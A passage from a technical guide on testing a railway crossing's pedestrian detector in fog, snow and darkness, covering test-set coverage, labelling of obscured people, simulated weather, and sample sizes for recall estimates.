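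The four counts add up to 1,346, the total for bad conditions, so each image has been counted once. An image of a rainy night must be listed under either rain or night, and readers can't tell from the counts how many there are. ACDC has about 1,000 images of each of the four conditions, but Sakaridis and colleagues recorded only one bad condition at a time, so it contains no foggy nights.

The earlier crossing example left out foggy and snowy nights to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose hourly weather records now give a fuller mix of winter conditions, and the audit shows that the night images were all taken in clear weather and the fog images all show thin fog.

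| Condition | People in test set | Test mix | Winter deployment mix | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9,500 | 95% | 35% | Far too large a share |
| Daytime snow | 100 | 1% | 12% | Too small a share |
| Thin fog by day | 100 | 1% | 3% | Too small a share |
| Thick fog by day | 0 | 0% | 5% | **Empty** |
| Clear night | 300 | 3% | 33% | Too small a share |
| Snowy night | 0 | 0% | 7% | **Empty** |
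| Thin fog at night | 0 | 0% | 2% | **Empty** |
| Thick fog at night | 0 | 0% | 3% | **Empty** |

The empty cells account for 17% of the people who cross in winter, and the detector's recall for them is unknown. The four measured conditions contribute 0.35 × 97 + 0.12 × 70 + 0.03 × 60 + 0.33 × 80, or 70.55 points, so overall winter recall is between 70.6% and 87.6%. The earlier figure of 83.15% would be right only if the detector found about 74% of people in the untested conditions. That is higher than its recall in daytime snow or thin fog, and the untested conditions are probably harder.

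Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues summarise the mismatch between two mixes in one number, the total variation distance. With p for the test mix and q for the deployment mix:

**distance = ½ × sum over conditions of |p − q|**

The distance between the two mixes runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. For the crossing it is 0.60, because the test set has 60 points too many clear days. The distance is a useful warning, but it can't replace the table. The original list of four conditions also gives 0.60, although it had no empty cells. If the test set matched the winter mix except that clear days replaced thick daytime fog, the distance would be only 0.05.

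The two mixes also have to come from different data. In a worked example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare 1,600 invented test scenarios with an estimated real mix and get a distance below 0.005, although they had deliberately added extra bad weather and darkness to the scenarios. The distance shrinks towards zero as they give less weight to prior expectations, which suggests that the counts representing the real world had the same proportions as the test set. They acknowledge that in practice both mixes often come from the same limited data. If the railway estimated its deployment mix from footage filmed between April and August, that mix would closely match a test set taken from the same footage, but neither would include snow.

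### Pairwise coverage

*SCOUT* (2025) describes coverage as the degree to which a dataset contains the conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten attributes with four values each have 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million. Pairwise coverage, a common compromise from software testing, requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes appears together at least once. The same ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 possible pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values to cover. A single image covers 45 of them.

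A smaller example for the crossing has three states of the air (clear, fog, falling snow), two of light (day, night), two of the ground (bare, snow-covered) and two of the lens (clean, dirty). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The number of pairs is 6 + 6 + 6 for air with each of the other attributes, plus 4 + 4 + 4 for the rest, which is 30. Six images are enough to cover them all:

| Air | Light | Ground | Lens |
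|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | Bare | Clean |
| Clear | Night | Snow-covered | Dirty |
| Fog | Day | Bare | Dirty |
| Fog | Night | Snow-covered | Clean |
| Falling snow | Day | Snow-covered | Clean |
| Falling snow | Night | Bare | Dirty |

Running this check on an existing test set gives the evaluator a short list of missing pairs to look for, such as fog at night. But these six images cover every pair and still leave out 18 of the 24 combinations, including a clear night with bare ground and a clean lens, which may be the most common winter condition. They also leave out fog at night with a dirty lens, and Mallak and Maalouf's simulator results show that evaluators can't predict the loss from a combination using the losses from single conditions. One image per pair is also far too few to measure recall.

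Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial selection for a different reason. The method ignores how often each condition occurs, so an overall score from such a test doesn't apply to the place of use. The objection is correct, but once each condition has enough images for its own score, weighting those scores by how often the conditions occur in deployment solves the problem. Representative sampling alone can leave too few examples of rare conditions. A random sample of 1,000 people from the crossing's winter mix would include only about 30 in thick fog at night.

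The evaluator needs the coverage check to find missing combinations and the deployment mix to weight the results. Both depend on the original list of conditions. If the list omits low sun reflecting off wet rails, a test set can cover every pair of listed conditions without containing any examples of that glare.

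## Collecting and labelling test images in bad conditions

The audit of the railway's test set found no images of thick fog, foggy nights or snowy nights. To fill those gaps, the railway needs new images and a record of who was in front of the camera in each one. The record is harder to get, because fog that hides a person from the detector can also hide them from whoever labels the image.

### People missing from the labels

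Suppose 100 people walk past the crossing's camera in thick fog. A labeller who works only from the images can see 70 of them and draws a box around each. The detector finds 63 of those 70 people and none of the other 30. Its apparent recall is 63/70, or 90%, because the 30 unlabelled people don't count as misses, but its true recall is 63%.

If v is the share of people the labeller marks, and u is the detector's recall on the people the labeller leaves out, then:

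**true recall = v × apparent recall + (1 − v) × u**

A detector can also find people the labeller missed. Suppose a second detector finds the same 63 people and 10 of the unlabelled 30. Its true recall is 73%, but its apparent recall is still 90%. The ten extra finds count as false alarms, so it scores worse than the first detector despite being better. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) left coarsely labelled fog images out of its detector tests for this reason.

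*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) measured how incomplete labels affect a model's score, using 2,500 driving images from Switzerland. Labellers first worked from each image alone, then completed the labels using video, lidar, a camera that records changes in brightness, and a clear-weather recording of the same place. The completed labels contained about 1.5 times as many objects. The study scored one model against both sets of labels on a combined measure of whether it found each object or area and how well the outlines matched.

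| Images | Score on labels from the image alone | Score on completed labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| Day | 58.3 | 49.4 |
| Night | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 46.5 |
| Snow | 52.4 | 42.2 |

The gap between day and night grew from 6.6 points to 10, so an evaluator with only the first set of labels would have missed about a third of it. The labellers also corrected mistakes in the second stage, so missing objects don't explain the whole drop.

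Thermal cameras, which record heat, give another indication of how much labellers miss in the dark. *A Paired RGB-Thermal Benchmark and the MaxSPD-YOLO Detector for Small Road-User Detection* (2026) compares separate labels for colour and thermal images of the same scenes. In the night part of the training set, the colour images had 8,838 boxes and the thermal images 22,402. In 81 night scenes, labellers marked nothing in the colour image but at least five objects in the thermal one. A detector that found everything in the colour labels would score 100% at night, yet might have found only about 40% of the road users. (Different teams labelled the two sets, so the ratio is approximate.)

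Some datasets exclude unreadable areas from scoring. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) excluded pixels that fog made uncertain, and *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020) excluded areas that at least two of three labellers considered unreadable. This is reasonable for comparing models on pixels with a reliable answer, but the railway can't exclude those areas from its scoring, because a train can still hit a person standing in one.

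Asking labellers to guess at what they can't see can produce wrong labels. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) reports severe errors in about 70% of BDD100K's 345 pixel-labelled night images, often with dark sky labelled as building. Having two people label each image catches some mistakes, but if fog hides a person from both of them, their labels will agree and the mistake will go unnoticed.

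### How ACDC labels what the image doesn't show

Sakaridis and colleagues built ACDC, with its paired bad-weather and clear-weather drives, in five steps:

1. Drive a route in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and keep only the stretches where the condition is strong. Drive the same route again on a clear day.
2. Match each bad-weather frame to a clear one by GPS, keeping the frames of both drives in order. Simply choosing the nearest point could pair frames from different passes on a route that loops, with the camera facing another way.
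3. Label a draft from the bad-weather image alone, leaving blank any pixel whose class is in doubt.
4. Use the clear image and the original video to fill in the blanks and correct mistakes. Whatever is still unclear stays blank and doesn't affect the score.
5. Compare the draft with the final version. The pixels whose label changed form a mask of the areas that were unreadable in the image alone.

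The result was 4,006 labelled images, divided almost equally among the four conditions. At 3.3 hours per image, the labelling took about 13,200 hours. MUSES took 4.6 hours per image, half of it on the second stage, which completed the labels. Both projects assigned pixels to 19 classes. A railway that only needs boxes around people would spend far less time on each image.

With such a mask, the railway could report that its detector found 63 of the 70 people who could be made out in the image and none of the other 30. This helps separate misses that training might fix from those that may need another sensor. Overall recall still has to count all 100 people.

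The mask can also be used to test whether a model detects degraded parts of an image. In the scoring method from the 2020 night-image study, a model may label any pixel "unreadable". That label counts as correct inside the mask and as an error outside it, so a model can't raise its score by labelling clear areas unreadable.

Even two-stage labels leave gaps. In MUSES, about a fifth of all pixels still had no valid label at the end.

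### Finding people who were there only in the fog

A clear image of the same street shows the road, signs and buildings, but not a cyclist who passed only on the foggy day, and it may show people who weren't there then. This is a serious limitation for the railway because its detector has to find people. A clear image from its fixed camera would match the background exactly but might not show the same people.

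Video is the easiest extra evidence to collect. If someone is invisible at 80 metres but walks to within 30 metres of the camera, the labeller can spot them there and follow them back through the earlier frames. Video doesn't help if the person never comes close enough to be seen.

At night, a thermal camera can show people the colour camera misses. For *LLVIP* (2021), a dataset of people in low light, labellers drew boxes on the infrared images and copied them to the matching colour images. The two cameras must take their pictures at the same moment and the images must line up, or the copied box may miss the person. *Why Existing Multimodal Crowd Counting Datasets Can Lead to Unfulfilled Expectations* (2023) notes that the image pairs in one dataset labelled only from thermal images were not strictly aligned.

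Automatic thermal labels can be good enough for training but unsuitable for a safety test, which needs to include people who are barely visible. In *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection*, Bouzoulas, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025) trained detectors on daytime thermal images and used them to label people at night. These detectors found 37% to 74% of the people that human labellers had marked, depending on the detector and its threshold, but colour-image detectors trained on the automatic labels mostly did better than those trained on the human ones. The researchers suggest that the human labels made training harder because they included people who were barely visible.

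Lidar works in the dark but is a poor source of labels in fog. In MUSES, 22% of labelled objects in fog had no lidar returns at all, and 43% had fewer than ten. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that the usual processing discards most returns from objects in dense fog. *FogDrive* requires at least five lidar points for a label, and its labels miss many vehicles beyond about 40 metres. *AmodalBox* (2026), an automatic labelling method, found at least 96% of pedestrians with more than 15 lidar points but only 16% of those with one to five, who made up nearly half of the pedestrians in its test data.

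Transferring lidar labels to camera images is another source of error. *R-LiViT* (2025), a dataset from roadside lidar, colour and thermal sensors, reports that transferred labels are inaccurate for small and distant objects, and its lidar and camera data were labelled separately.

Radar works better in fog but locates objects less precisely. The radar used in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) could separate directions about 1° apart, which is 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. From its data, a labeller could tell that someone was there, but often not where to draw the box.

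Staged targets avoid depending on sensors. The railway could close the crossing on a foggy morning and have staff walk past at recorded times and distances, in different clothes. If a labeller who doesn't know the schedule marks 70 of 100 walks, v in the formula above is about 0.7. The railway could use that figure to correct the recall it measures on ordinary footage, provided the fog, distances and clothing are similar. Staged walks also put people in the footage when few members of the public are out. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) found comparatively few people and vehicles in its images of dense fog and attributes this to fog discouraging travel.

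### Waiting, travelling or making fog

If the camera is fixed, waiting for bad weather ensures that every image shows the right place. A visibility sensor could start the recording whenever visibility drops below a kilometre. If the crossing had as much fog as Zagreb Airport, the railway could expect about 50 fog events between September and February. A mild or unusually clear winter could still delay the test by a year.

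Travelling can yield more images of bad weather, but it doesn't guarantee many of any one kind. Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Finland, for two weeks each in February and December 2019. They recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled every hundredth. That gave them about 4,000 images of snow or rain, 1,000 of light fog, 1,000 of dense fog and 5,500 of clear weather.

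The railway could put temporary cameras at crossings that get more fog or snow, but it should also measure recall there on clear days to separate the effect of the site from the effect of the weather.

A fog chamber provides fog on demand. The best-known one in this research is in Clermont-Ferrand and belongs to CEREMA, a French public body. In tests for *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), nozzles filled the chamber with water droplets until visibility fell to 10 metres. The fog then thinned over about ten minutes until visibility passed 300 metres, while instruments recorded the change. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) used the chamber with a car, road signs and mannequins of a man, a woman and a child. Because nothing in the scene moves, labels made without fog are also correct in fog.

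A fog chamber also works for moving objects. For *A New Real-World Video Dataset for the Comparison of Defogging Algorithms* (2023), researchers moved a model car one step at a time and filmed each position in clear air and in several densities of fog. They then joined the frames into videos in which each foggy frame has a matching clear frame with the car in the same place.

The main limitation is size. According to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the French chamber is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high. A person 25 metres away in 50-metre visibility keeps as much contrast as one 100 metres away in 200-metre visibility, but appears four times as tall, so a detector that finds people in the chamber could easily miss them at the longer distances that matter for trains.

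A closed track allows tests at full distance with staged targets. It is most practical for tests in the dark, because fog and snow usually still depend on the weather.

### Keeping the test separate and describing its conditions

Sakaridis and colleagues split ACDC by place to avoid the overlap that a random split causes. No location in the test set appears in training, even in different weather. Within each recording, they chose images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. Bijelic and colleagues assigned whole recordings of 5 to 60 minutes, from different places, to either training or test.

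How to split the images depends on where the detector will run. If the railway plans to install it at many crossings, it should keep all images from some crossings for the test. If it has only one crossing, it should hold back whole days, and keep all images of a fog that lasts past midnight on the same side of the split. The test should also include many separate spells of bad weather, because 600 images from two mornings only show how the detector handles those two mornings.

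Each image needs a measured severity as well as a word such as "fog", because definitions vary. One French road standard uses "fog" only for visibility below 400 metres, instead of the usual 1,000. Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, so they had people tag the conditions every ten seconds of driving. For every image, the railway should record the visibility and light level beside the camera, and any snow or dirt on the lens.

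To estimate recall at the crossing, the railway should choose images from its recordings at random within each band of severity, including those in which the labeller can't see anyone. Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately chose varied and complex scenes in severe weather for ACDC. This makes it a demanding test, but its scores don't estimate performance in typical fog.

The test images have to stay out of training and every decision about the detector. ACDC reserves 500 images of each condition for the test and withholds their labels, so researchers have to submit their results for scoring. A railway could have a separate team keep the labels. The railway should use other images to choose between versions of the detector and set the detection threshold. If developers add a foggy test image to the training data because the detector failed on it, the railway has to drop every image of that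 spell of fog from the test and collect new ones.

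## Testing with simulated fog, snow and darkness

The railway could wait a whole winter for thick fog, and even then labellers might not be able to see everyone in it. Simulation can avoid both problems. An evaluator takes clear images in which labellers have marked every person and uses software to add fog, snow or darkness. If the software changes nothing else, the labels stay correct, even for someone the fog hides completely. The evaluator can also choose how thick the fog is and compare the same scene with and without it. Such a comparison is rarely possible in real weather because, as *FogDrive* points out, fog arrives together with changes in lighting and traffic.

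The drawback of simulated fog is that a detector may perform better in it than in real fog, or fail for different reasons. How serious this is depends partly on the method that produced the images.

### Filters, rendering and generated images

A filter alters the pixels of a photograph by a fixed rule, without using information about distance. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their test, ImageNet-C, includes snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. Its fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, so a person 10 metres away fades about as much as one 100 metres away. Filters also reproduce snow poorly because they have no information about which surfaces it would settle on, and a filter that only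 darkens a daytime photograph adds no headlights or street lamps.

Physical rendering applies the fog formula to every pixel according to its distance, so distant objects fade more than near ones. *FogDrive* gets exact distances from CARLA, a driving simulator, and provides each scene in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. But the streets are computer-generated, and the dataset labels only vehicles with four or more wheels, so testers can't use it to measure how well a detector finds people.

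To add fog to a real photograph, software usually has to estimate how far away everything in it is. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* describes Clear2Fog, a rendering program that works this way. One distance estimator placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave it far too clear in the finished image. Clear2Fog uses a different estimator that handles the sky better, but on a standard driving test about 19% of its distances were wrong by more than 25%. If visibility is 100 metres, a person 50 metres away should keep 22% of their contrast, but they would keep 30% if the software placed them at 40 metres.

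The colour and brightness of the fog can be wrong too. Programs that copy the colour of a clear sky produce bluish fog, whereas real fog is nearly grey. Real daytime fog averaged about 64% of maximum brightness in one collection of images and 85% in another, yet Chaar and Weidl describe pure white as a common setting. Clear2Fog limits the brightness to the range found in real images, but it keeps the sharp shadows of a sunny day, which real fog would soften.

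A fixed camera makes rendering easier because the railway can measure the distances to the track, the platform and the fences just once. A person is about as far away as the ground at their feet. The railway could also start from images taken on overcast days, which have fewer sharp shadows.

Generative image editors work from a written instruction, such as "add heavy rain with wet road surfaces". They can put snow on roofs and light the street lamps at night, because they have learned from many pictures what such scenes look like. However, they may also change or remove the objects the detector is supposed to find.

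World models are generative models that produce a video of a scene as it develops, often in response to actions such as steering. This makes them attractive for testing self-driving cars, where each decision changes what the camera records next. They have the same faults as image editors. In addition, a pedestrian may change shape or vanish between frames, and if the model generates the whole scene, there is no original photograph to supply the labels. The railway has less need of a world model because its cameras are fixed to posts.

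### How realistic the images look

The testing company Advai compared filters with generative editors in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used six methods to turn 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC into foggy, rainy, snowy and night-time versions. Three vision-language models then compared each new image with the original, with instructions to accept it only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The researchers also gave the models 40 real photographs of each condition.

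| Method | All four conditions | Fog | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus (generative) | 95% | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (generative) | 90% | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| GPT-Image-1 (generative) | 86% | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Flux Kontext (generative) | 63% | 74% | 93% | 18% |
| imgaug (filter) | 26% | 62% | 8% | 16% |
| Albumentations (filter) | 24% | 64% | 3% | 13% |
| Real photographs | 96% | 99% | 92% | 100% |

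The best generative editor had about 3.6 times the acceptance rate of the best filter. Filters came closest in fog, which can be simulated with little more than lower contrast and some haze.

The two rates in the table measure different things, because the models judged the real photographs one at a time, without a clear-weather original to compare them with. The table therefore does not show that Qwen's snow is as realistic as real snow. The rejected real photographs may show snow too light to be obvious, while the image editors may exaggerate snow, so an evaluator who kept only accepted images could leave mild weather out of the test set.

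Three models judged the images, without human raters, and their acceptance rates differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 44% of the altered images, GPT-4o 72% and Claude Sonnet 4 76%. Gemini also accepted 99% of the real photographs, so it may have detected faults that the other two missed. The four generative editors ranked in the same order with or without Gemini's votes, and Ruck and colleagues recommend using the acceptance rates only to rank methods.

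They also measured realism without relying on the models' judgments. They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to convert every image into a list of features, then calculated how far each altered image lay from real photographs of the same condition. For snow, the average distance was 1.6 for real photographs they had set aside and 6.3 for the best artificial images. For night, the figures were 2 and 130. By this measure night is by far the hardest condition to imitate, but the measure is questionable for dark images. Some of Flux's night images were almost completely black, yet they scored closer to real night than convincing images with street lamps and headlights did.

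#### When the editor removes a car

Filters and generative editors tend to fail in opposite ways. Nearly all of imgaug's rejected images were rejected because they looked artificial, while most of those from Qwen and GPT-Image-1 were rejected because the scene had changed. In one of Qwen's images, the fog looked realistic, but a black car and a white van had disappeared.

Such changes make the old labels wrong. If an editor deletes 4 of 100 people and the labels stay the same, a perfect detector scores 96%. From the published counts, changed content alone accounts for roughly 3.5% of all judgements on Qwen's images and 10% of those on GPT-Image-1's. These are shares of judgements, not of deleted objects, but they are large enough to matter for a detector with a miss rate of a few percent. (All these editors date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.)

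Checking every edited image by eye would catch many deletions in snow or rain. It is much less reliable in thick fog, because a person the editor deleted looks the same as one hidden by the fog. Rendering only fades people and doesn't remove them from the scene, so it is the safer choice for the railway's fog tests.

### Raising the intensity until the detector fails

Most tests with filters use a few fixed severities. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, instead looked for the point at which a detector first fails. Their procedure is:

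1. Run the detector on a clear image and record the class and position of the object it recognises best.
2. Apply a weather filter, starting at an intensity of 0% and rising in steps of 2.5%.
3. Run the detector again at each step, and stop when the class changes or the new box no longer overlaps the original one enough.
4. Record that intensity and average it over all the images.

The test used 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and filters for fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness and darkness. A higher average means the detector kept the same answer under stronger filtering.

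| Detector | Fog | Snow | Darkness | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.0% | 36.5% | 98.8% | 71.9% |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1% | 15.1% | 90.5% | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0% | 19.3% | 88.6% | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 54.2% | 12.5% | 88.5% | 39.6% |

#### What 50% fog means

An intensity of 50% is half of the filter's maximum setting. It doesn't mean that visibility has halved, and it can't be converted to metres, because the filter receives only the image and the intensity, not the distances to objects. Suppose a filter halves the contrast of everything in the picture. Real fog would do that to a person 20 metres away when visibility is about 86 metres, and to a person 100 metres away when it is about 430 metres, so no single fog would do both.

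Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that someone must map the intensities to measured visibility or rainfall before the limits are of practical use. Until then, the results can help a railway compare detectors but not decide when to slow its trains. A full mapping may not exist for a filter that ignores distance.

Rendered fog avoids this problem because its density has a physical meaning. Chaar and Weidl's four densities correspond to visibilities of about 100, 50, 33 and 25 metres, if visibility is taken as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. The recall of their detector trained on clear images fell by about a quarter at 100 metres, to 0.276, then to 0.196 at 50 metres and 0.123 at 33. Their name for the 100-metre fog, "light", could mislead, because it would count as thick in the railway's list. They tested nothing between 100 metres and clear air.

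#### The average and the reference

The average fog intensity at which a model first fails is a poor safety limit, because many images fail well below it. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous above 70% fog, its average point of first failure. The standard deviation was 18.4 percentage points, so if the failure points follow a normal distribution, about 5% of images had already failed at 40% fog. The intensity at which the first few percent of images fail would be a better starting point for a limit.

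The procedure treats the detector's output on the clear image as the correct answer. This saves labelling, but the score then measures whether the answer changes, not whether it is right. If the detector mistakes a signal post for a person in the clear image and keeps doing so in fog, it counts as robust. If it misses a child in the clear image, the score does not count the miss. Using only the best-recognised object makes the test even easier, because that object is often large and close, while the railway's main concern is a small, distant person.

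Labelling the people in the images would fix most of this, because the evaluator could then record the visibility at which the detector first misses each person, and count anyone it missed in clear air as a failure from the start.

Some filters also don't get steadily harder. With the snow filter, the detectors' confidence dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5% and then gradually recovered, so a detector may first fail at 2.5% and still work at 50%. Because all the detectors lost confidence at the same point, Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drop to the filter. The low snow scores may reflect how the filter adds snow more than how the detectors would perform in real snow.

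#### Artificial darkness that barely hurts

The darkness results are the least believable. The detectors' answers did not change until the images were around 90% to 99% dark, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can operate effectively at night. But in Mahin and colleagues' test on real night images, every detector, including Faster R-CNN, lost about half or more of its clear-day score. The two tests used different measures and training data, but such a large disagreement probably comes mainly from the darkness filter.

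A darkened daytime photograph keeps the low noise of a picture taken in good light. It also lacks headlight glare and the blur from a long exposure, so it can't replace an image taken at night.

### Whether results carry over to real images

ImageNet-C gave researchers an easy way to compare models, but its scores combined a model's general accuracy with its robustness to image damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs and 66% as many in fog, so it was better in both cases, but its advantage was smaller in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published a relative score, which measures how much a model's errors increase from undamaged to damaged photographs.

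Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two more systematically. They estimated the accuracy to expect on shifted images from a model's ordinary accuracy, and counted only what exceeded it:

**effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from the ordinary score**

If models that score 90% on ordinary photographs usually score 78% on shifted ones, a model that scores 90% on the ordinary photographs and 80% on the shifted ones has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points. "Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models in 213 settings and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but the gains were small.

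This result is a good reason to distrust scores on filtered images, but it doesn't settle whether simulated fog predicts performance in real fog. The natural changes that Taori and colleagues studied were newly collected photographs, objects in unusual settings and successive frames of video, none of which isolated the effect of bad weather.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the more direct comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took models trained on clear driving images to assign a class to every pixel, and scored each one on images altered with the ImageNet-C filters at the middle severity and again on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that one predicts the other perfectly.

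| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The table doesn't fully support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that artificial damage is a reliable stand-in overall and that researchers don't need to photograph real conditions. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. The frost filter predicted the fog results better than the fog filter did, which suggests that some of these correlations reflect which models are good in general. The brightness filter makes pictures lighter, so it was unlikely to predict performance at night.

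Filtered snow gave the best prediction, even though Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks quite unlike real snow. Clear2Fog's results also suggest that more realistic images aren't necessarily more useful. In 440 comparisons, people judged its fog more realistic than an older method's 93% of the time. But when detectors trained on each kind of fog and then on real fog, their scores on real foggy images were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.272 and 0.279 mAP. That comparison used the same distance estimates for both methods, so it mainly tested the colour and brightness of the fog. Ruck and colleagues may be right to advise against using filters in safety tests, but we can't establish that from how real the images look.

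A simulated test can also favour the wrong detector. In the Clear2Fog study, one detector trained on 270,000 clear images and another on the same images with simulated fog. Scores are mAP:

| Training images | Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |

An evaluator who ran only the simulated test would have reported a gain of about 21%, but there was no gain on 1,140 real foggy images. Both real-fog scores are very low, partly because those images came from a different country and camera, so the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit. Chaar and Weidl found that training on very heavy fog raised recall in such fog from 0.076 to 0.232. The comparison weakens the case for that result, because they made their training and test fog with the same software and didn't test on real fog.

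Simulated images were more useful as a supplement to real ones. Detectors trained first on Clear2Fog's simulated fog of mixed densities and then on real fog scored 0.261, compared with 0.255 for detectors trained on real fog alone. The improvement appeared only when the learning rate was ten times higher than usual. At the usual rate, adding simulated images made the result slightly worse.

### Checking a simulator before relying on it

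Before an evaluator uses simulated images for a condition with no real ones, the simulator should reproduce results for a condition with both. The railway has real images of 100 people in thin fog, so it can run this check:

1. Choose clear images from the same camera, with people at similar distances and in similar clothes.
2. Add fog to them at the visibilities recorded for the real foggy images.
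3. Run several detectors on the clear, real foggy and simulated foggy images, without changing their thresholds.
4. Compare how far recall falls in real and simulated fog, in total and for near and distant people separately.
5. Compare the order of the detectors in real and simulated fog.

The drop and the order can disagree, as these invented results for two simulators show:

| Detector | Clear | Real thin fog | Rendered fog | Edited fog |
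|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 60% | 74% | 61% |
| B | 96% | 66% | 79% | 58% |
| C | 95% | 71% | 83% | 64% |
| D | 93% | 55% | 70% | 69% |
| Average | 95% | 63% | 77% | 63% |

The rendered fog ranks the detectors correctly, as C, B, A and D, but it is too easy, lowering recall by about 19 points instead of 32. The railway could use it to choose a detector but not to estimate how many people that detector will miss. The edited fog produces exactly the right average drop, so an evaluator who compared only the averages would have trusted it. But it ranks D first, although D is the worst of the four in real fog.

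Four detectors are a bare minimum, since a useless simulator would rank them correctly by chance one time in 24. Including detectors with different training data makes the check stricter, because simulated fog may make detectors trained on fog from the same software look better than they are. The railway should also decide beforehand how large a difference in the drop it will accept.

Passing the check in thin daytime fog is some evidence that the simulation is also reliable for slightly thicker daytime fog with the same camera. It is little evidence for foggy nights, when lamps light up the fog, and no evidence for snow. A few dozen staged walks on one or two foggy mornings would allow a second, rougher check for thick fog. Until then, the railway should treat recall in rendered thick fog as an optimistic estimate, because real fog probably removes more information from the image than rendered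 fog does.

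## Scoring each condition: sample sizes and detection thresholds

Once the railway has test images of every condition, it can calculate the detector's recall for each one. Each recall is measured on a limited number of people and at a single detection threshold. A poor detector can score well by luck if the images show too few people. If the threshold was chosen using clear-day images, the detector can also miss many more people at night than its owner intended.

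### How many people each condition needs

Suppose the detector finds all 30 people in the images of snowy nights. Its true miss rate there could still be well above zero. If it misses a share p of people, the chance that it finds n people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the result for one person gives no information about the next. With p at 10% and n at 30, that chance is about 4%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

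**if the detector misses none of n independent people, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n**

Thirty people therefore support a limit of about 10%, and 300 people support a limit of 1%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) gives the exact number for 1% as 299 with no misses. The railway would need 473 people to support the same limit with one miss, and 628 with two.

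Drug researchers use this rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients, with n as the size of the subgroup. For the railway, each condition is a subgroup, so finding 10,000 people on clear days doesn't lower the limit for snowy nights. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, in fog, a labeller who can't see everyone will record too few misses.

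When the detector does miss people, the railway can use an approximate 95% interval:

**recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n)**

In the crossing's original test set, the detector found 60 of 100 people in fog. The formula gives 60% ± 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the width of that range would require four times as many people.

The approximation is poor for very small samples, which need an exact calculation. Mahin and colleagues' night images contained only 22 trucks. Three of their five detectors each found 5 of the trucks, which the paper reports as a recall of 0.2273. The exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, so the sample is too small for the last three decimals to be meaningful.

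Even with only 22 trucks, chance is unlikely to explain why the same three detectors did worse at night. They found 50% to 59% of the trucks on clear days, which is above the whole interval. Faster R-CNN found 9 of the 22 (an interval of 21% to 64%) and DETR found 8 (17% to 59%). Their clear-day recalls, 56% and 49%, lie inside those intervals, so the night images aren't enough to show that truck recall fell for these two detectors.

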